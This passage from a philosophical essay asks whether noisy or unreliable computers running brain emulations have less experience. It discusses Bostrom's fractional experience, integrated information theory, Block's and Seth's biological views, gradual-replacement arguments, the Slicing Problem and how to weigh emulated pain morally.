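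We can apply their formulas to von Neumann's memory unit, which flips by mistake with probability e. Differentiation is −log₂(1 − e), and specification is (1 − e) log₂[2(1 − e)]. Since the unit has no parts to separate, φ is the smaller of the two.

| Probability of a flip | Differentiation | Specification | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
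| 25% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The value peaks at about 0.43, when the unit is wrong roughly 26% of the time. On Bostrom's account, more noise always means less experience, but here a perfect part contributes nothing by itself and some noise raises the value.

A larger system can get its alternatives in other ways. Mayner and colleagues mention that grouping fine states into coarse ones can make a deterministic system unpredictable at the coarser grain, because states in the same group may lead to different groups. Changes in the surroundings can have the same effect. Coarse-graining removed noise in the four-state example, but it can also introduce noise, and that noise may be what allows a system to count at all on this measure. The four-gate circuit would score zero at the grain of its gates if they never made errors and nothing disturbed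 them. The computer that simulates the circuit would still have a φ of zero, but for a different reason: it isn't integrated as a whole.

### Noise in the program and noise in the circuits

Bostrom's account left it unclear why a faulty switch should reduce experience when a program that draws random numbers doesn't. Integrated information theory has an answer because it describes a physical system at the level where the system's causal structure is strongest. For an ordinary computer, that level is somewhere in the circuits, so the description doesn't include the emulation's neurons.

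If an engineer programs each neuron to misfire 20% of the time, the emulation may talk nonsense, but the gates work as before and their integrated information stays about the same. If the engineer instead makes the gates noisier and adds enough error correction, the emulation will talk normally, but the integrated information may rise or fall. On this theory, we therefore can't infer anything about experience from the point at which the emulation's behavior breaks down.

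| Change | Behavior | Experience, if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the neurons in the program | May break | Little or no change |
| Program random errors | May break | Little or no change |
| Add noise to the circuits, with error correction | No noticeable change | May increase or decrease |
| Use a chip wired like the brain | No change | May go from almost nothing to a full human experience |

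Kanai and Ma take a position between this one and ordinary functionalism. They think that whether a stored-program computer qualifies depends on the organization of both its hardware and the virtual system it runs.

### Block and Seth on biology

In 2025, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth each set out doubts that any conventional chip would be enough for consciousness, however it was wired. Block's paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, relies on a distinction between a role and its realizer, which is whatever fills the role. In the box, switch A has the role of registering light, and its realizer could be a metal contact or a person raising a hand. Block (2001) had already used this distinction, in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, to separate functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, from those who identify it with the biological process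 that fills the role.

*Does consciousness require biology?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2025), describes how the newer paper develops the idea. Block thinks theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes that underlie the brain's computations. One candidate is the chemical side of the brain's electrochemical signaling. He considers whether neurons need chemistry to inhibit one another, but admits that some electrical connections also do this. He doesn't claim to have found the crucial process, and says that if biology matters, explaining why will take a breakthrough.

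A more detailed emulation wouldn't satisfy him. A level 6 program tracks neurotransmitter concentrations, but the computer running it contains no neurotransmitters. Still, he may not insist on human chemistry. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him about the paper, describes him as open to other chemical reactions that did the same physiological work.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns objects that anything that fills one role has a lower-level role of its own, so Block is arguing about which level matters. It also questions how these processes could affect a person except by changing when neurons fire, which another mechanism might do equally well. Block replies to the first objection that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that consciousness depends on anything at that level. The second objection is harder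 to answer, because without a mechanism nobody knows what an experiment should look for.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. Computer designers separate software from hardware, but he sees no such separation in brains. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a buildup of damaging chemicals, so their signals also help keep them alive. Seth thinks the brain's predictions about the world grew out of its more basic task of regulating the body, and that this task extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A computer running an emulation does not regulate or rebuild itself in this way.

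He also draws on the idea of "mortal computation." Digital computers can run the same program on different machines because they continually correct their errors, which takes energy. He argues that brains use too little energy to work this way, so if they compute at all, their computations are inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. Von Neumann's repeated votes, for example, would take too much energy for a brain.

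These points make it less obvious that a brain is a kind of computer, but they don't show that experience requires life, and Seth says his arguments don't disprove the alternative. Saad points out in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many close links between biology and consciousness would leave open whether AI can be conscious. For instance, the need to stay alive might thoroughly shape human experience even if something without that need could also have experiences.

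### What these theories make of Joe

Functionalists can answer all three views with the original replacement series, because if silicon can't support experience, Joe's experience must fade or stop suddenly during the replacement. Someone who denies that an emulation has any experience to lose therefore still faces Chalmers's argument, because the loss then happens earlier, when the person is turned into the emulation.

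On integrated information theory, experience may be lost later in the operation than one would expect. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) show in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* that treating a group of parts as a single unit, and considering only its inputs and outputs, can raise Φ above the value for the separate parts. A chip that replaces one neuron might count as such a unit. If it does, and the surgeon keeps the brain's wiring, Robot could have the original person's experience.

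But suppose the surgeon then moves the chips' work, one chip at a time, to a central computer that sends the same signals at the same moments. The theory predicts that Robot ends up with only scattered fragments of experience, even though Robot still talks about the game as before. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses a similar gradual replacement to argue against the theory's claim that a simulated brain would be unconscious. *The unfolding argument* raises a related problem for any theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure, since different patterns of connection can carry out the same function. Defenders of the theory have to accept that Robot could be badly wrong about its own experience.

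To defend the biological view, Seth borrows Block's reply that the argument begs the question, because anyone who thinks experience depends on the material should expect it to change when the material does. He adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing, which fits Block's objection that Joe's introspection isn't working properly. However, people who miss a change in a picture usually see it once someone points it out, whereas Joe could examine his experience indefinitely and never discover that it had almost gone.

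Seth also answers that no surgeon could carry out the operation. Nitric oxide, which neurons use to signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. Like Godfrey-Smith, he expects differences in timing, metabolism and electrical fields to change how the whole system behaves. If Joe's behavior changes along with his experience, there is nothing strange about him. Seth thinks we can learn little about the actual world by imagining that the operation succeeds when we have good reason to believe it can't.

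That is a fair reply to an argument about what the laws of nature permit, and the stronger of Seth's two answers. But it works only if the differences are large enough to show in the patient's behavior. Seth allows that computers might approximate human intelligence well enough for practical purposes. If a simulation of the visual areas could send the rest of a living brain signals within the normal range of variation, the patient would still praise the red uniforms, and Seth would have to say whether the patient was seeing them. An emulation good enough to be the first in a degraded series would probably contain such a simulation. Someone who holds Seth's view must either predict that the patient's behavior would change, which an experiment could in principle test, or accept that the patient is as mistaken as Joe.

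## What each answer implies for amounts of experience and welfare

Suppose ten emulations of the same person each undergo an hour of the same severe pain. They run on gates that each have a 10% chance of giving the wrong output, but no errors happen to occur in any run, so all ten groan and complain exactly as they would on perfect gates. Even if we assume that a good enough emulation can feel pain whatever hardware it runs on, the earlier accounts disagree about how much pain there is.

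Part of the trouble is that "half an experience" can mean five different things:

| Meaning | What one emulation has | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| A duller experience | A milder pain | Damage that also changes the emulation's judgments, or fading like Joe's |
| An experience with parts missing | Pain in one arm instead of both | Loss of one region, or a recording in its place |
| Half the quantity of an unchanged experience | The same severe pain, but half as much of it | Equal noise in every part during an error-free run |
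| A borderline case | Neither definitely pain nor definitely no pain | A vague boundary between running a program and not running it |
| A 50% chance of a full experience | All of the pain or none of it | A sharp threshold at an unknown level of noise |

The term "fractional experience" should refer only to a reduced quantity of an otherwise unchanged experience, such as half the quantity of the same pain. A mild pain is a whole experience with low intensity. Pain in one arm is also a whole experience, though it covers less of the body. In a borderline case, there is no definite amount of pain. A 50% chance of pain describes our uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and if we found the threshold, we would learn that each emulation had all of its pain or none.

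Two of the meanings don't fit the error-free runs well. If the pain were duller, all ten emulations would be as wrong about their experience as Joe is about his. If only part of the pain were lost, there would be no reason for that part to go before the rest, because the noise is equal everywhere.

### Counting the hours

If experience depends only on what actually happens, the noise makes no difference and the ten emulations have 10 hours of pain in total. Bostrom thinks the quantity falls, and the two illustrative measures from earlier show how far it might fall. At an error rate of 10%, the measure 1 − 2e gives 0.80 of a stream per emulation, or 8 hours of pain in total, while information capacity gives 0.53, or 5.3 hours. Both figures are averages over the gates.

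Now suppose there is a sharp threshold of reliability, below which gates produce no experience at all. If we don't know where the threshold is, we know only that there are either 10 hours of pain or none, because all ten emulations have equally reliable gates. At even odds, the expected amount is 5 hours. We would also expect 5 hours if a separate coin toss decided whether each emulation felt pain, but the chance that all ten or none did would be only 2 in 1,024. With a shared threshold, running more emulations doesn't average out the risk.

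The even odds are only an assumption. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 50%, there is an 80% chance that it is above 10%, and the expected amount is 8 hours. This distribution gives the same expected amount as 1 − 2e at every error rate. Someone who cares only about expected pain would therefore act the same on both views, even though one implies exactly 8 hours of pain and the other implies either 10 hours or none.

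| Answer | Hours of pain |
|---|---|
| Experience stays constant | 10 |
| Quantity falls, measured by 1 − 2e | 8 |
| Quantity falls, measured by information capacity | 5.3 |
| Sharp threshold, even odds | 10 or 0 (expected 5) |
| Borderline cases | No figure without a moral rule |

If the emulations are borderline cases of consciousness, no discovery could tell us how many hours of experience to count. We would need a moral rule for such cases. A cautious rule might count all 10 hours, and a strict one might count none. Another might weight the hours by the degree to which it is true that the emulation is conscious, so a degree of 0.5 would give 5 hours.

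If cases are weighted by degree, those that barely fit a concept can matter a great deal to someone who maximizes a total, if there are enough of them (Open Philanthropy 2016, notes on a conversation with the essayist Brian Tomasik). For example, a billion emulations each in pain to degree 0.0001 for an hour would count as much as 100,000 hours of definite pain.

Bostrom suggests that we could treat fractional numbers of minds as a more exact version of our ordinary concept, which is too imprecise for these cases. He thinks this would have no practical use until someone builds systems for which the number matters. A more exact concept would give us a figure, but if several served equally well, choosing one that gave 8 hours over one that gave 5.3 would itself be a moral decision.

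### When the pain itself changes

Error-free runs keep the quality of the pain fixed, which isolates its quantity. Bostrom warns against looking for fractional experience in infants, simpler animals or people who are falling asleep, because the character of the experience differs too in those cases. As someone loses consciousness, awareness may break into fragments that become briefer and rarer. The quantity of each experience may also fall, but that isn't obvious.

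Suppose some errors occur in the parts of our ten emulations that process pain. The emulations now rate the pain 4 out of 10 instead of 8, ask for less medicine and find it easier to concentrate. Unless the errors affect only their reports, the pain is probably milder, but there are still ten full hours of it in total. If half the intensity is half as bad, those ten hours are as bad as 5 hours of the original pain.

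Someone who thinks that noise also reduces the quantity to 0.8 might lower the figure again, to 4. But the computers are no longer doing what the original program would have done, so it isn't clear which program to use in judging how reliable their gates are. Noise could also make the pain worse, or affect each emulation differently. We would then have to examine all ten, because we couldn't work out how bad their pain was from the error rate alone.

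The essay *Experience size* argues that experiences can differ in size as well as intensity. Closing one eye gives a rough idea of a smaller experience, because the visual field seems to shrink while everything still in view looks the same. Similarly, two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither ache is more intense. If errors in an emulation affect only signals from the left arm, they might remove the ache there and leave the one in the right arm unchanged.

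The essay doesn't specify how the badness of the parts adds up. If two aches are twice as bad as one, removing one from each emulation makes the ten hours as bad as 5 hours of the original pain. If two aches are only 1.5 times as bad as one, the ten hours are as bad as about 6.7 hours of the original pain.

Size also affects how we count experiences when a brain is split. When surgeons cut the fibers connecting a person's hemispheres, the result may be two streams of experience, each covering about half of the body. According to *Experience size*, Bob Fischer, whose team at Rethink Priorities compared welfare across species, would give each stream perhaps 0.99 of the original capacity for welfare. An ice bath would then be 1.98 times as bad after the operation as before. The essay instead treats each stream as about half as big, and puts the total at about 0.99 of the original.

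It would be strange if cutting a brain's connections nearly doubled the harm of an ice bath. On the other hand, each of the two subjects would feel cold everywhere they could feel anything, and it isn't clear that a smaller field of sensation would make this less bad for them.

### Less pain that feels the same

Bostrom says that a fractional pain is less pain in the same way that there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do. It is neither milder nor smaller in the sense just described. The comparison explains how there could be less pain even if it feels the same, but it doesn't show that pain can come in fractions.

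The comparison has an odd consequence when durations differ. Suppose two painful runs both turned out to be error-free, one lasting 60 minutes on perfect gates and the other 70 minutes on gates with a 10% error rate. On the measure 1 − 2e, the longer run contains less pain, equivalent to 56 minutes (70 × 0.8) compared with 60. But it is hard to believe that its subject was better off, because that subject went through everything the other did and then ten more minutes of pain.

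The same thing happens with whole numbers. If two identical copies of a person each suffer for 40 minutes, there are 80 minutes of pain in total, more than if one person suffers for 60. Yet neither copy would have reason to trade places with that person. The quantity of pain affects the total suffering in the world but not how bad the pain is for each subject.

### Degrees of consciousness

Philosophers also disagree about whether one creature can be more conscious than another, and some think the question is confused. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the main objections to degrees of consciousness fail. Lee also argues that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, add that it makes sense to compare how conscious two creatures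 are.

In *The Light & the Room*, Lee explains degrees of consciousness with the common metaphor that a conscious being has a light on inside. The light is whatever makes the being feel any way at all, and the lit room is everything it feels. One being is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever the light turns out to be. A more intense or complex experience isn't enough, just as a taller tree isn't more of a tree. Consciousness could also come in degrees without having borderline cases. Some things have more mass than others, but everything either has mass or doesn't.

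This doesn't support Bostrom, even if the light consists in running the right program and unreliable computers run it to a lesser degree. Those computers would then have less of what makes a system conscious. But Lee says that two rooms can't differ in their light without differing in how they are, so a lower degree of consciousness would change what the pain was like, whereas fractional quantity is supposed to leave it exactly the same.

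Copying a brain also shows that the quantity of experience differs from the degree of consciousness, because it doubles the quantity without making either brain more conscious. So even if Lee is right that consciousness comes in degrees, we need a separate argument to show that experience can come in fractional quantities.

Lower degrees of consciousness might still matter morally. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could be better or worse because they differ in degree of consciousness. If noise lowered that degree, the ten emulations might suffer less even though each had a whole stream of experience. But Joe's problem would return if the lower degree changed something the emulations made judgments about.

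### Slicing a water computer

If computers can be conscious, it may be possible to create more experience without adding any material. The Slicing Problem, a thought experiment, uses this to challenge computational theories of consciousness. It resembles Bostrom's split computer, but with water pipes instead of copper wires. A stream of water represents 1 and no stream represents 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output pipe. A single stream misses the cup and goes down a drain.

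The pipes and gates have the same shape from front to back, so a thin sheet can divide every stream lengthwise without changing what any gate does. When someone presses a button, the sheet slides in and creates two independent computers running the same program. Dye added to the water on one side never reaches the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and rejoins the streams.

Suppose the computer runs one reliable emulation that is in pain for an hour. If each half has its own experience, one sheet turns 1 hour of pain into 2, and nine sheets turn it into 10, even though the amount of water stays the same. This may seem objectionable because a button makes a whole experience appear or disappear, or because more experience ought to require more matter.

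Someone could accept what Bostrom calls Unification and say that the identical halves share one experience. But if we then slightly change the signals in one half, a second experience must appear immediately, at some later threshold, or gradually as the halves become more different. In the first two cases, a tiny change again creates a whole experience. In the third, there is fractional experience and no obvious way to decide which half contributes the fraction.

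Unification also has a disturbing moral consequence. If three people are suffering in slightly different ways, making their mental states identical would leave only one experience of suffering. This might count as an improvement even if it required making one person's suffering worse.

A computationalist who accepts two experiences can answer the worry about suddenness fairly well. The sheet takes time to slide in, and Bostrom's partly doubled computer suggests that different parts of the experience would double at different times, so the change could be fast without happening all at once. We would still need to explain how each part doubles.

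As for the water, Tomasik (2013) points out that no law conserves consciousness as physical laws conserve mass and energy. The sheet changes how the computer's parts can affect one another, which should matter on a theory that bases experience on organization. The Slicing Problem makes this consequence easy to picture, but it doesn't show that the theory contradicts itself.

We could also give each half only half the original computer's moral weight, so that the total stays at 1 hour however many sheets we insert. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* describes this view, along with Almond's argument that a mind matters more when its hardware has more redundancy. But if weight is divided this way, doubling the thickness of every pipe would double the importance of the pain, even though the computation stayed the same. The essay's tentative conclusion, like Bostrom's, is that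 thickness matters little or not at all.

Theories that base experience on physical fields, such as the electric fields around neurons, could also avoid the problem. Dividing a field would leave each part with less energy, and perhaps less experience, so the total wouldn't grow. But the Slicing Problem favors such a theory only if the amount of experience must scale with matter or energy, which computationalists have no reason to accept.

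### Should 0.8 of a pain count for 0.8 as much?

If fractional quantities exist, a simple argument supports weighting them linearly. Two systems that each have half the quantity of a pain are supposed to have as much pain together as one system with the whole quantity. If equal amounts of the same pain are equally bad however we distribute them, each half must be half as bad as the whole. Squaring the quantity would give each half a weight of 0.25, so the two together would count for only half as much as the whole. At 0.8 of a stream each, our ten emulations count for 8 hours under the linear rule and 6.4 under the squared rule.

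This argument assumes that only the total matters. Someone who thinks we owe equal concern to every subject might give each emulation full weight, since all ten are begging for the pain to stop. Reducing Suffering describes a hypothetical scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body and helps both halves recover. The law would give each resulting person a full vote, and most of us would probably care more about the two of them than about the original person. The Global Priorities Institute also lists, as an open question, how to weigh the number of subjects against the number of experiences they have.

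Tomasik once proposed that if there are two versions of your brain and you can't tell from the inside which one you are, both deserve equal moral weight. The noisy emulations can't tell that their gates are unreliable, so this rule gives them full weight, or 10 hours. But as he notes, the rule assumes we already know how many of "you" there are, which is what Bostrom's fractions are about. He later called the rule slightly inadequate, partly because it is hard to say what counts as telling two minds apart.

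Linear weighting, on which half as much pain is half as bad, therefore seems right for someone who accepts fractional quantities and cares about total pain. But people who accept it could still disagree about how much less reliable the gates would have to be to halve the pain, because there is more than one way to measure reliability. On the measure 1 − 2e, raising the error rate from 0% to 10% removes 2 of the ten hours, and raising it from 10% to 20% removes 2 more. On information capacity, the first increase removes 4.7 hours and the second only 2.5.
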